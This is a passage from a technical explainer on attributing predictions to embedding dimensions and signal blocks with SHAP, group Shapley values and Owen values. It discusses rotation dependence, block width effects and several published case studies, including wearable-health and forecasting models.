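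None of this holds if the change mixes the record with the vital signs. If the first dimension in the table were the record and the second the vital signs, their credits would be 3 and −2 before the rotation onto the weights. Afterward, the new coordinates would have credits of 1 and 0, but the first would combine 60% of the record's value with 80% of the vital signs' value. Neither a signed sum nor a group Shapley value over the new coordinates would measure the record's contribution alone. Principal components computed from a joined embedding have this problem because each component usually combines dimensions from several blocks.

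### When training favours particular axes

Other coordinates would work equally well, but training may be more likely to produce some than others. Interpretability researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture or training makes the layer's own axes special.

The usual cause of a privileged basis, in which the axes have special status, is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative coordinate with zero. If a vector is rotated before this step, no later matrix can generally undo the effect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that such functions encourage features to line up with the axes, although features often don't. It gives word embeddings as an example without a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions whose preferred directions seldom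 coincided with the standard axes. The networks' activations aligned with the functions' preferred directions, so the standard axes have no special status of their own.

Penalties can also favour certain axes. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights is 7 for the weights (3, 4) but only 5 for (5, 0), so it favours coordinates in which few dimensions matter. A penalty on squared weights is 25 for both, and rotation does not change it, though it does discourage extreme shears, such as the one with weights (3, −26).

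The optimiser also matters because Adam, a common one, scales each parameter's update separately, which makes its behaviour depend on the choice of coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) rotated the gradients of language models before Adam's scaling step, and this nearly eliminated the few dimensions with extreme values that such models usually develop. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which rotating the training basis removed these extreme values without loss of performance. Adam can therefore produce extreme values in a dimension that has no particular meaning, and that dimension can still rank high by mean absolute SHAP if its values vary widely.

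The best direct evidence that axes carry meaning comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target, such as a dimension of another model, they found the single dimension that correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after random rotations, which would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary.

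The original axes had a small but consistent advantage over randomly rotated ones. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. They also matched brain responses better, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one reading experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. For linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. The advantage between models was close to zero before training and grew during it.

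Linear readouts also put more of their weight on a few dimensions in the original coordinates than after rotation. A linear prediction head is the same kind of readout, so for models that have one, this is some reason to take SHAP credit seriously when it is concentrated on a few dimensions.

However, a rotation fitted to the targets did much better than the original axes in every comparison, so most of the relevant information is not aligned with single dimensions. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" and note that a privileged dimension may still respond to several unrelated things. A correlation of 0.27 explains only about 7% of the variance. Their result shows that the dimensions of these models are better than random directions on average, but it doesn't show what any particular dimension means.

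Per-dimension readings are easier to justify with a tree head, because each split tests one coordinate. A split at x₁ = 0 becomes a diagonal boundary after a 45-degree rotation, and a tree can only approximate a diagonal with many small steps. The SHAP values of a fixed forest therefore describe splits that exist on those dimensions, but they don't give the dimensions a meaning outside that forest. Bakowski's forest, for example, used Word2Vec vectors, whose axes are probably arbitrary. Another Word2Vec run could produce an equally useful embedding with the information about word origin on different dimensions.

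Interpreting a single dimension is safest when the dimension has a definition outside the model, as with the unencoded drug entries in the hip-fracture model. For a learned dimension, the analyst should not only identify a plausible cause of axis preference but also check that the dimension predicts the named property better than dimensions of randomly rotated embeddings do, and that a matching dimension appears when the encoder is retrained from a different random start. The analyst can skip both checks when claiming only that this particular head, in these stored coordinates, responds to dimension 212. That narrower claim can be useful for debugging or for deciding which stored numbers to drop.

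### SensorFM: comparing 35 health predictions

In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP values for each embedding dimension to compare how different predictions depend on the same embedding. They trained their model, SensorFM, on more than two billion hours of unlabelled data from the wearable devices of five million people. Its input is one day of minute-by-minute data on 34 measures, such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature. They trained it to fill in parts of this record that they had hidden.

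The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a separate linear head for each of 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 people in three other studies. The tasks include age, diabetes, smoking, depression scores and sleep problems. For each person, they took the mean and standard deviation of the embeddings across all days and reduced these to 50 principal components. In 34 of the 35 tasks, these heads predicted better than heads trained on hand-designed summaries of data from the same sensors.

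The SHAP analysis maps each head back to the embedding's original dimensions, before the reduction to 50 components, with the same kind of collapse as in the hallucination detector. If the rows of V are the components and β holds the head's weights on them, the effective weights on the original dimensions are Vᵀβ. The analysis takes a dimension's SHAP value to be its effective weight times its value. This is exact only if each dimension has a mean of zero, which the method assumes.

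Averaging the absolute SHAP values over people gives each task an importance profile, with one number per dimension. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared the profiles of every pair of tasks. They call the measure cosine similarity in their results section and figure, but define a different measure in their methods section. There, they divide each profile by its largest value, sum the absolute differences between the two profiles, and rescale the total so that identical profiles score 1 and the most different pair scores 0.

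Some of the similar profiles were expected, such as those for weight and body mass index, and those for ASCVD and Framingham, two scores for cardiovascular disease risk. Less obviously, the profile for sleep impairment resembled that for perceived stress, and HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, had a profile similar to that of PHQ-8, a depression score. The paper interprets similarity as the degree to which tasks use the same embedding dimensions, and presents the comparison as a way to see what physiological meaning they share.

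The similarity between two tasks' importance profiles depends on the embedding's coordinates. Suppose an embedding has two independent, normally distributed dimensions with equal spread, and two tasks have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their predictions are uncorrelated, but their importance profiles are identical because absolute values discard the sign. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). The predictions stay the same, but the profiles no longer overlap.

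This problem affects SensorFM, which reduces its embeddings to 50 components, trains heads on the component scores, and then maps the SHAP attributions back to the embedding's dimensions. Rotating the embeddings before the reduction would not change the scores, apart from possible changes of sign. The heads would therefore make the same predictions, but the attribution profiles over the embedding's dimensions would be different. Profiles over the 50 components would stay the same, although they would still depend on how the dimensions were scaled.

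The expected pairs do little to validate the method. Two heads with nearly proportional weights will have similar profiles in any coordinates, so strongly related outcomes should have similar profiles whether or not the axes mean anything. Interpreting the unexpected pairs requires inferring shared physiology from similar profiles, and the example with uncorrelated predictions shows that this inference can fail. Dimensions that vary a lot will also tend to rank high for many tasks, which makes the tasks' profiles look alike.

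The links may still be real. SensorFM's axes could be partly privileged, since the model was trained with a variant of Adam. Comparing the similarities with those from randomly rotated embeddings would test this. A more direct method is to run two heads on the same people and correlate their predictions, which no change of coordinates can affect. This would be especially useful for insulin resistance and depression, because the two labels come from different studies. If the predictions correlate, body weight or age could be the reason, since the embedding predicts body mass index and age with correlations of 0.81 and 0.92.

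Narayanswamy and colleagues also trained heads on the 50 components together with age, sex, body mass index and race. The embedding's average share of the attribution rose from 82.7% for the smallest version of SensorFM to 87.3% for the largest, which they interpret as less reliance on demographic information. If the share adds up absolute SHAP values over dimensions, it depends on the embedding's coordinates, and the 4.6-point rise could partly reflect how the credit was split among them. Their accuracy results support the same conclusion without relying on that split. Adding demographic data raised the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores by 0.068 for the smallest version but by only 0.009 for the largest.

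## Grouping dimensions into signals

A prediction head may take thousands of dimensions as input, but the analyst usually wants to compare a handful of signals. This requires one score for each signal's block of dimensions. Four ways of computing this score are common, and they can rank the same model's blocks differently.

### Four scores for a block

Let G be a block with |G| dimensions, and let φ_d be the SHAP value of dimension d for one example. Summed SHAP adds up the signed values:

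Σ φ_d (over d in G)

This is the block's net push on the output, up or down, when each dimension is a separate player. Summed absolute SHAP ignores the signs:

Σ |φ_d| (over d in G)

It measures the total amount of pushing, so +3 and −3 count as 6 instead of 0. Average absolute SHAP per dimension divides this total by the block's width:

(1/|G|) Σ |φ_d| (over d in G)

It measures how much a typical dimension of the block moves the output.

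The group Shapley value uses whole blocks as the players. With g blocks, it is

Φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ {G}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of other blocks. It measures how much the output changes when all of the block's values replace background values at once, averaged over the orders in which the blocks can enter.

To rank blocks across a dataset, analysts average each block's score over examples. If the score is summed SHAP or the group Shapley value, they should take its absolute value before averaging, as in mean absolute SHAP.

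A block's width affects each score differently. Suppose every dimension has a SHAP value of size 0.01 with a random sign. The summed absolute SHAP is then 15.36 for a block of 1,536 dimensions and 0.64 for a block of 64, a ratio of 24. The summed SHAP values typically have magnitudes of about 0.39 and 0.08, a ratio of only about five, because most of the positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute SHAP per dimension is 0.01 for both blocks.

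Dividing by width doesn't make the comparison fair, though. Adding 64 dimensions that the head ignores to a block of 64 halves the average per dimension without changing any prediction. Rotating the axes inside a block can also change both absolute scores, and it can change summed SHAP if the head is nonlinear. It never changes the group Shapley value.

### When summed SHAP equals the group Shapley value

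Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that a block's summed SHAP values equal its group Shapley value if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one block and the blocks are statistically independent of one another. This holds even if dimensions within a block interact or are correlated. Each block's score is then its function's output for the example minus that function's average output.

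The proof uses conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP doesn't need the independence condition, because its v(S) splits into one term per block regardless of correlations. The two interventional scores therefore always agree for a linear head.

With conditional SHAP, correlation alone can make the sum of a block's per-dimension attributions differ from the attribution the block gets when treated as a single feature. Suppose block A contains the dimensions a₁ and a₂, and block B contains b. All three are always equal, at 0 for half the examples and 1 for the rest, and the head outputs b. For an example with all three at 1, knowing any one of them raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the three dimensions share the increase equally and get 1/6 each. Summing these gives 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, but treating each block as a single feature gives 1/4 for each. Interventional SHAP gives 0 for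 A and 1/2 for B with either calculation.

Jullum and colleagues measured the gap between the two scores in simulations with ten normally distributed inputs. For linear models, the gap grew as they raised the correlation between inputs from 0 to 0.9. They then held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small when that correlation was weak. Adding products of two inputs from different groups to the linear model did not widen the gap.

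Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, show why such products make no difference. They study the remainder

R = Φ_G − Σ φ_d (over d in G)

by breaking v(S) into the effect of each input alone and further effects that appear only when certain inputs are present together. The ordinary Shapley value splits a joint effect equally among the inputs involved. The group Shapley value splits it equally among the blocks involved. So if a joint effect of size ε involves m dimensions from k blocks, and c of those dimensions belong to G, it adds this to G's remainder:

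ε × (1/k − c/m)

This is zero when an effect involves only dimensions from G, or just two dimensions from different blocks. It is not zero when an effect involves two dimensions from G and one from another block.

Au and colleagues suggest using the remainder to quantify higher-order interactions between groups. A nonzero remainder shows that v contains such interactions, although with conditional SHAP these can come from correlation rather than from the head. A remainder of zero doesn't rule them out, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and an interaction that involves equally many dimensions from each block leaves no remainder.

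In one simulation, Jullum and colleagues used a nonlinear model with interactions only between pairs of inputs from different groups. They found a large gap even at zero correlation, where this algebra implies there should be none. They estimated each v(S) from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may be the reason.

### How width changes a block's share

The head x₁x₂y, used earlier to show the effect of rotation, is the simplest case in which the two scores differ. Block A contains x₁ and x₂, and block B contains y. The output is 1 only if all three dimensions are present, so each gets 1/3. Summing within blocks gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, while treating each block as a single unit gives them 1/2 each.

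If A has d dimensions and the output needs all of them as well as b, summing gives A a share of d/(d + 1). At 1,536 dimensions that is 99.9%, while the group Shapley value is still 1/2. A wide block doesn't always gain from summing, however:

| The output is 1 if these are present | Summed SHAP of A and B | Summed SHAP of A with d dimensions | Group Shapley value of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's dimensions and b | 2/3 and 1/3 | d/(d + 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
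| At least one dimension of any block | 2/3 and 1/3 | d/(d + 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| b and at least one of A's dimensions | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/(d + 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the last row, A's dimensions can substitute for one another but nothing can substitute for b, so A's share shrinks as it gains dimensions. So no simple correction for the number of dimensions can turn summed SHAP into the group Shapley value.

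Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analyse the same three-player game in a market for training data. A provider whose data is useful only together with another provider's is due half the payment, but can raise this to two-thirds by submitting the data under two names. With k names the gain is (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)), which approaches 1/2. They prove that no payment rule can both pay every submitted name its exact Shapley value and prevent gains from splitting, and they propose calculating the values for clusters of related data instead. The designer's choice of layer width has the same effect in an embedding, although nobody makes that choice to collect more credit.

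In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) also write about training data but recommend summing. They object to the group Shapley value because a group's score can change when somebody splits a different group. In the example where the output needs everything, splitting B into two players, both needed, lowers A's score from 1/2 to 1/3. Lee and colleagues add an axiom that a group's value must not depend on how the rest of the data is divided. They prove that the sum of individual Shapley values is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with group versions of the usual ones. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, since it is generally not a Shapley value of the game between groups and takes longer to compute.

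The two recommendations depend on different things being fixed. A training example exists before anyone puts it in a group, so a sum over examples has a stable meaning. An embedding's dimensions depend on the layer's width and on chance during training, whereas the list of signals usually comes from the data. The group Shapley value is therefore the better choice for an embedding if the analyst can defend the list. If the list is disputable, for example because a sensor's recording and its summary statistics could count as one signal or two, the analyst should report the values under both groupings.

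Summing can also accumulate estimation error. Lee and colleagues note that the error of a group's sum can reach √|G| times the Euclidean length of the vector of individual errors, where |G| is the number of dimensions in the group. For 1,536 dimensions, √|G| is about 39.

### A wearable sensor with 4,800 dimensions

*Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) reports both absolute scores for the same model. The model detects hair pulling and skin picking using three kinds of sensor in a wrist-worn device. Motion sensors record acceleration and orientation, thermal sensors record heat from nearby skin, and time-of-flight sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces. The data are 8,151 recordings of 81 people performing 18 gestures, of which eight imitate the target behaviours and ten are other actions, such as drinking from a cup.

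A separate encoder for each sensor divides a recording into 12 time segments and represents each segment by 128 numbers, which makes 1,536 dimensions per sensor. Three more blocks of 64 dimensions each represent 156 summary statistics of the motion data, 33 summary statistics of the thermal data, and the person's demographic details and body measurements. The joined vector has 4,800 dimensions. The head is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and one output per gesture.

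The researchers ran Deep SHAP on the joined vector, with training vectors as background. They explained the raw score, or logit, of whichever gesture the model predicted, and averaged the results over the test set of 1,627 recordings from 16 people.

| Block | Dimensions | Summed absolute SHAP | Average per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-flight sequences | 1,536 | 12.72 | 0.00828 |
| Motion sequences | 1,536 | 10.34 | 0.00673 |
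| Thermal sequences | 1,536 | 1.68 | 0.00109 |
| Thermal summary statistics | 64 | 0.79 | 0.01241 |
| Motion summary statistics | 64 | 0.73 | 0.01135 |
| Demographics and body measurements | 64 | 0.36 | 0.00569 |

Time-of-flight sequences account for 48% of all absolute SHAP, the largest share of any group. The thermal summary statistics account for only 3% but have the highest average per dimension. Thermal sequences rank near the bottom by that average.

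The paper concludes from the averages that the summary statistics are the most informative inputs per feature, and that a few of them "each carry disproportionate weight". The averages can't support these conclusions. A learned layer mixes all 33 thermal statistics into each of the 64 dimensions, so the dimensions don't correspond to individual statistics. An average also doesn't show whether a few dimensions account for most of the total. The averages depend on how many dimensions each block has, which is a design choice. With 24 time segments instead of 12, the sequence blocks would be twice as wide. Padding probably lowers the sequences' averages too, because a recording of average length, about 70 time steps, fills only seven of the 12 segments and leaves the other five without data.

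The totals are a better guide to which blocks move the output, and the time-of-flight and motion sequences have much larger totals than the thermal sequences, even though the blocks are equally wide. However, the totals don't measure how well each sensor can predict. The researchers also trained a model on each sensor alone and scored it by F1, which combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of cases the model finds. They averaged F1 over nine classes, one for each target gesture and one for all other gestures.

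| Sensors in the model | F1, nine classes | F1, target gesture or not |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.484 | 0.972 |
| Thermal | 0.470 | 0.945 |
| Time-of-flight | 0.614 | 0.960 |
| All three | 0.700 | 0.985 |

The motion sequences have six times the SHAP total of the thermal sequences, yet the motion model's nine-class F1 is only 0.014 higher than the thermal model's. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because all three single-sensor models also include demographics and body measurements, and the motion and thermal models include their own summary statistics. Adding each sensor's summary statistics to its sequences gives SHAP totals of 11.07 for motion and 2.47 for thermal, still a ratio of 4.5. In the simpler task of telling target gestures from others, the motion model scores higher than the time-of-flight model, although time-of-flight has the higher SHAP total. The F1 scores come from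 a single test set of 16 people, so the small differences may be noise.

The ratio of 4.5 and the nearly equal F1 scores are compatible. A head that has all the sensors may rely mostly on motion data even if the thermal data contains much of the same information. Summed absolute SHAP also counts positive and negative contributions that cancel, so the motion block's net effect could be much smaller than its total. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that time-of-flight and motion "dominated discriminative power". The SHAP values can't establish that, because they credit blocks for raising the logit of the predicted gesture even when the prediction is wrong.

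The group Shapley value would have avoided both the cancellation and the dependence on width, and with only six blocks, it could have been calculated over every coalition.

### Grouping by source or by correlation

Grouping by source is the obvious choice when each signal has its own encoder, and the resulting scores can be interpreted directly. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas recommend grouping by practical meaning for this reason. In one example, where a model predicts bowel disease from the activity of thousands of genes, they used published sets of related genes as the players, which left 23 sets with 4,834 genes. Because 23 players form over eight million coalitions, they estimated the Shapley values from a sample of 5,000.

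*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) uses group Shapley values to compare three employers' models of which job applicants would stay for more than 90 days. The models take the answers to 42 questions about seven traits, such as collaboration and emotional control, and a composite score for each trait. The paper treats each trait's six answers and composite score as one player. When a trait is absent, it draws all seven values from one other applicant. Replacing the values one at a time would create applicants whose composite scores contradicted their answers. Replacing whole blocks of an embedding has the same advantage, because each block contains values that the encoder produced for a single example, although blocks from different examples may still not fit together.

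Collaboration had the largest average score across the three models, with mean absolute values of 3.65, 4.15 and 4.72 percentage points, but emotional control scored higher at the first employer, at 3.76. Alidaee and colleagues point out that these numbers describe existing predictions. Measuring the accuracy lost without a trait would require re-estimating the model without it.

Grouping by correlation puts dimensions that vary together into one block. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes a version that builds the groups by hierarchical clustering on mutual information, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. If the blocks are nearly independent, interventional and conditional group values will nearly agree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) adds that grouping can make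 attributions more stable. But correlated dimensions often come from different sources, and if a block combines motion and time-of-flight dimensions, its attribution can't be separated by sensor. Even a block from a single encoder may carry information about several signals.

A simulation by Au and colleagues shows how much the choice of grouping can matter. They created three groups of ten inputs. The second group was a near copy of the first, and the third was almost unrelated to both. The outcome depended on what the first two groups had in common and, half as strongly, on the third. With prediction error as the value function, the group Shapley values were 4.12, 4.01 and 1.54. Grouping by correlation would merge the first two groups, and the reported scores imply that the merged group would get about 7.9 and the third about 1.8. Neither set of scores is wrong. The first measures how the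 model's reliance is divided among three sources, and the second measures how much the model relies on what two of those sources share. Removing either one of the first two groups and retraining the model left its error almost unchanged, while removing the third and retraining raised the error by 1.01.

### Hierarchies and Owen values

An analyst who wants scores for the blocks and for the dimensions inside them can use the Owen value. It averages a dimension's marginal contribution only over orders in which the members of each block enter one straight after another. For dimension d in block G, it is

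Ω_d = Σ_T Σ_S w(T) w(S) [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {d}) − v(T ∪ S) ]

where T runs over sets of other blocks and S over subsets of the remaining dimensions of G. The weight w(T) is the ordinary Shapley weight for a game among the blocks, and w(S) is the weight for a game among the dimensions of G. The Owen values in a block add up to its group Shapley value. In the example where the output needs a₁, a₂ and b, they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If every block has a single member, they are ordinary Shapley values, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes.

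Restricting the orders also reduces computation. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with six players in blocks of two, three and one. The Owen value of a player in the block of two requires eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for its Shapley value. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several inputs belong to the same channel of evidence.

The same idea extends to more levels, as in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which applies it to images. The wearable sensor data has a natural hierarchy. The motion signal divides into a sequence and summary statistics, the sequence into 12 time segments, and each segment into 128 dimensions. Owen values for the segments would show which part of a gesture moved the output, and they would still add up to the score for the motion signal.

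The partition explainer in the SHAP software library computes Owen values over a tree of inputs. The analyst can supply the tree, or the software can build one by clustering correlated inputs. The shape of the tree affects how credit is divided. Suppose the output is 1 only if the motion, thermal and time-of-flight blocks are all present. With no hierarchy above the blocks, each gets 1/3. If the tree first joins motion and thermal, and then joins that pair with time-of-flight, time-of-flight gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. A tree built from correlations can therefore give a signal more credit simply because it correlates with little else, so any report of Owen values should include the tree.

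### Revealing blocks in a fixed order

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, avoids both summing and averaging over orders. The model forecasts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. The method divides the input into named groups, such as seasonal pattern, recent trend and promotion. It starts with every input at a baseline value, reveals the groups one after another in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change in the forecast when it appears:

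contribution of group k = f(groups 1 to k revealed) − f(groups 1 to k − 1 revealed)

The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and the baseline prediction. The groups here consist of original inputs, but the method would work the same way for blocks of an embedding.

Kechyn first tried summing SHAP values within groups. The sums were close to zero for groups with very few positions and for groups whose positive and negative values cancelled. For a product almost always on promotion, the promotion group's sum could be close to zero, which would suggest that the model did not use promotions.

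When attributions cancel in a group's sum, the sum may still reflect the group's effect accurately. If the model adds up its inputs, and one position in the group raises the forecast by 3 while another lowers it by 3, revealing the whole group also leaves the forecast unchanged. The background data may also explain part of the promotion result, because the promotion gets no credit if the background examples are on promotion too.

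With a fixed order, the credit depends on which order the analyst chose, as Kechyn acknowledges. If the output changes only when two blocks are both present, the block revealed last gets all the credit. For the invented patient introduced earlier, the record gets 40 points and the vital signs get 10 in one order, while in the other the record gets 20 and the vital signs get 30, so either signal can rank first.

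Kechyn describes this as the trade-off for an exact decomposition that uses only measured changes in the prediction, but the group Shapley value is an average of such changes and adds up just as exactly. Using a single order also saves little computation. With three groups, one order requires four predictions, and all six orders together require eight.

The paper tests its attributions by masking or revealing input positions in order of importance and comparing the effect on the forecast with that of a random order. Over 30 series, the ranking did better than random in both tests (p < 0.001 for masking, p < 0.01 for revealing). But the tests rank single positions, apparently by their SHAP values, so they don't validate the groups' contributions or the chosen order.

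A fixed order does suit questions that specify an order. For example, a hospital that already has patient records may want to know how much adding vital-sign monitors would change its predictions. For the invented patient, the change is 10 points. The group Shapley value of 20 doesn't measure this, because it also counts what the vital signs would add without the record.

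## From embedding blocks back to the original inputs

A block's score describes a single signal only if the block's encoder received only that signal. The hip-fracture model meets this condition. Van de Beld and colleagues trained an encoder for each signal separately, then the head, and finally everything except the image encoders together. The last stage could adjust the vital-signs encoder to suit the patient data, but for any one patient the vital-signs block still depends only on the vital signs.

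Other encoders receive several signals at once. SensorFM, for example, turns 34 measures from a wearable device into one embedding. In the hallucination detector, a language model processes the sources, question and answer together, so no group of dimensions belongs to the sources alone. A model with a separate encoder for each signal can also mix them if it has cross-attention layers, which update one signal's vectors using another's. After such a layer, an audio block also contains information about the video. An analyst can test for mixing by replacing one signal with the same signal from another example and checking whether any other signal's block changes.

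### An output that ignores an input both dimensions carry

Suppose an encoder turns two inputs, a and b, into the dimensions a + b and a − b, and the head averages them. The output is then ½(a + b) + ½(a − b) = a. If a = 1, b = 3, and both inputs have a mean of zero in the background data, the closed form for linear heads gives the dimensions SHAP values of 2 and −1. With a and b as the players instead, a gets 1 and b gets 0.

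| Dimension | Value | SHAP value | Part due to a | Part due to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a − b | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both dimensions depend on b, but its two effects on the output cancel. If b were 300, the dimensions would get attributions of 150.5 and −149.5 while the output stayed at 1. An analyst who labelled the first dimension as a's block and the second as b's would report that b lowers the output. The group Shapley value doesn't help, because each of these blocks is a single dimension. Putting both dimensions in one block gives the correct total of 1 but doesn't divide it between a and b.

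### Passing credit back through the encoder

One remedy is to divide each dimension's credit among the inputs that produced it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, proposed a rule for this called G-DeepSHAP. It extends Deep SHAP from the layers of a neural network to any series of linear models, networks and tree ensembles. For one background example, the credit of input i is

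φᵢ = Σ (φ_d / Δ_d) × c_{i,d}

where the sum runs over the embedding's dimensions. Here φ_d is the credit of dimension d, Δ_d is the difference between its values in the explained example and the background example, and c_{i,d} is the part of that difference due to input i. The final credits are averages over many background examples.

G-DeepSHAP gives the correct attributions for the example above. Against a background of zeros, both dimensions have a credit of 0.5 per unit of change. The inputs contribute 1 and 3 to the first dimension's change and 1 and −3 to the second's, which gives the amounts in the last two columns of the table.

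But the rule can fail even for this linear model. If a and b are both 1, the second dimension is 0 in both the explained example and the background, so its credit and its change are both zero. The published rule sets their ratio to zero, so the second dimension passes no credit back to the inputs. The first dimension has a credit of 1 and divides it equally, so b gets 0.5 although the output doesn't depend on b. Exact ties are rare in continuous data, and using many background examples reduces their effect.

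A more general problem with nonlinear heads is that passing credit back to the inputs preserves the distortion from counting a wide block as many players. If an encoder copies the patient record into both x₁ and x₂ of the earlier head x₁x₂y, G-DeepSHAP gives the record the summed score of 2/3, although the record and the vital signs would get 1/2 each if they were the two players.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased relative to the true interventional Shapley values. It can also produce different credits for two models that compute the same function. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding patterns that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend exact methods or interpretable models where feasible.

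Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP on a model that recognises handwritten zeros, in which a network passes image features to a tree ensemble. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that use only the model's outputs. When they hid the top 10% of pixels, it did about as well as IME, a sampling method for Shapley values, and better than KernelSHAP.

The method also works when several companies own parts of a model. In a simulated lending system, a bank's model used a fraud score and a credit score from two other models. SHAP on the bank's model ranked both scores highly, which would tell an applicant little. Each company could pass the attributions back through its own model without revealing that model to the others, provided they all used the same background examples. The resulting attributions showed, for instance, that the credit score relied heavily on the time since an applicant's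 last delinquency.

Van de Beld and colleagues applied the idea only to the hip-fracture model's block of pre-operative patient data. For the patient with a predicted risk of 80.7%, needing help to move from bed to chair accounted for 8 of the block's 46 points. For the patient with a predicted risk of 1.2%, a femoral neck fracture accounted for 9 of the 31 points by which the block lowered the prediction. Their printed formula uses the block's total contribution where G-DeepSHAP uses the change in each dimension, so it is unclear whether they followed the original rule exactly.

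Because this encoder received only patient data, the calculation adds detail within the block without changing the ranking of the five signals. If the encoder had also received the X-rays, some of the 46 points might have been attributable to them.

### Making the original inputs the players

A more direct remedy is to make the original inputs the players and run the whole model, including the encoder, for every coalition. In the example with a and b, the embedding with only b present is (3, −3), which the head averages to 0. With only a present, it is (1, 1), which the head averages to 1. So a gets 1 and b gets 0, without any rule for dividing up the dimensions. This works for any encoder, however thoroughly it mixes the signals.

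The main drawback is the computation: with five signals and 100 background examples, explaining one example takes up to 3,200 runs of the encoder and head. This extra work is unnecessary if each encoder receives only one signal. Replacing a whole signal with a background example's then has the same effect as replacing its block, so each block's interventional group Shapley value is already that of its original signal.

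SHAP usually needs replacement values for absent inputs, as it does for absent embedding dimensions. Some forecasting models don't need them because they accept histories of any length and any set of covariates (additional inputs such as temperature). *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this flexibility to explain two pre-trained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. In the study, the models forecast electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg for the next 24 hours.

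The seven players were four periods of past demand, an indicator for Sundays and public holidays, temperature, and sunlight. When a coalition excluded a covariate, Hertel and colleagues removed it from the input instead of replacing it. They removed the oldest demand data by starting the history later. For later gaps, they marked the values as missing in Chronos-2 and deleted the rows in TabPFN-TS. Evaluating all 128 coalitions took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

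Neither model can make a forecast with no inputs, so average demand over roughly the previous year serves as the value of the empty coalition. Raising that average by 70 megawatts would lower each of the seven players' credits by 10 megawatts.

Withholding inputs avoids unrealistic mixtures of two examples, but it assumes that the model handles missing inputs sensibly. It is also closer to conditional SHAP than to interventional SHAP, because a forecast from partial inputs is the model's estimate given the inputs that remain. A covariate can therefore get credit for how the model would use it if past demand were missing, even if the model ignores it when past demand is available.

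Past demand received 89% of the absolute SHAP for Chronos-2, and the three covariates together received 11%. Yet without the covariates, the model's average error was 37% higher, at 214 megawatts instead of 156. The SHAP values are now assigned to the right inputs, but their size still does not show how much accuracy depends on those inputs.

### A calendar input that contains past data

*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to two more models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, and to other kinds of data, such as Madrid traffic and New York subway ridership. At least three of the four models mix the covariates with the past series inside the network, so the embedding has no block for the calendar alone.

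To withhold inputs, Kreusel and colleagues passed the missing positions to TimesFM-3's internal mask. The model normally fills missing values with zeros or interpolates between their neighbours, and interpolation would have revealed some of the withheld data.

They compared seven ways of encoding the hour, weekday and holidays, and computed SHAP values for two of them. Both are target encodings, which replace a calendar category with an average of the series being forecast. For traffic at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the covariate might be the average past traffic at 3 p.m. on Tuesdays. One version uses a single covariate and treats holidays as an eighth weekday. The other uses two covariates, one for hour and weekday and one for hour and holiday. Four periods of past values are also players, so the first version has 32 coalitions and the second has 64. The researchers evaluated all of them.

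The covariates received 20–34% of the absolute SHAP on holidays but at most 14% on other days. For one holiday in Madrid, the effects of the two covariates nearly cancelled out in TiRex-2, and its forecast was too high. The accuracy results suggest that this was a wider problem, since TiRex-2's average holiday error was 2.16 without covariates, 2.10 with two and 1.26 with the single covariate.

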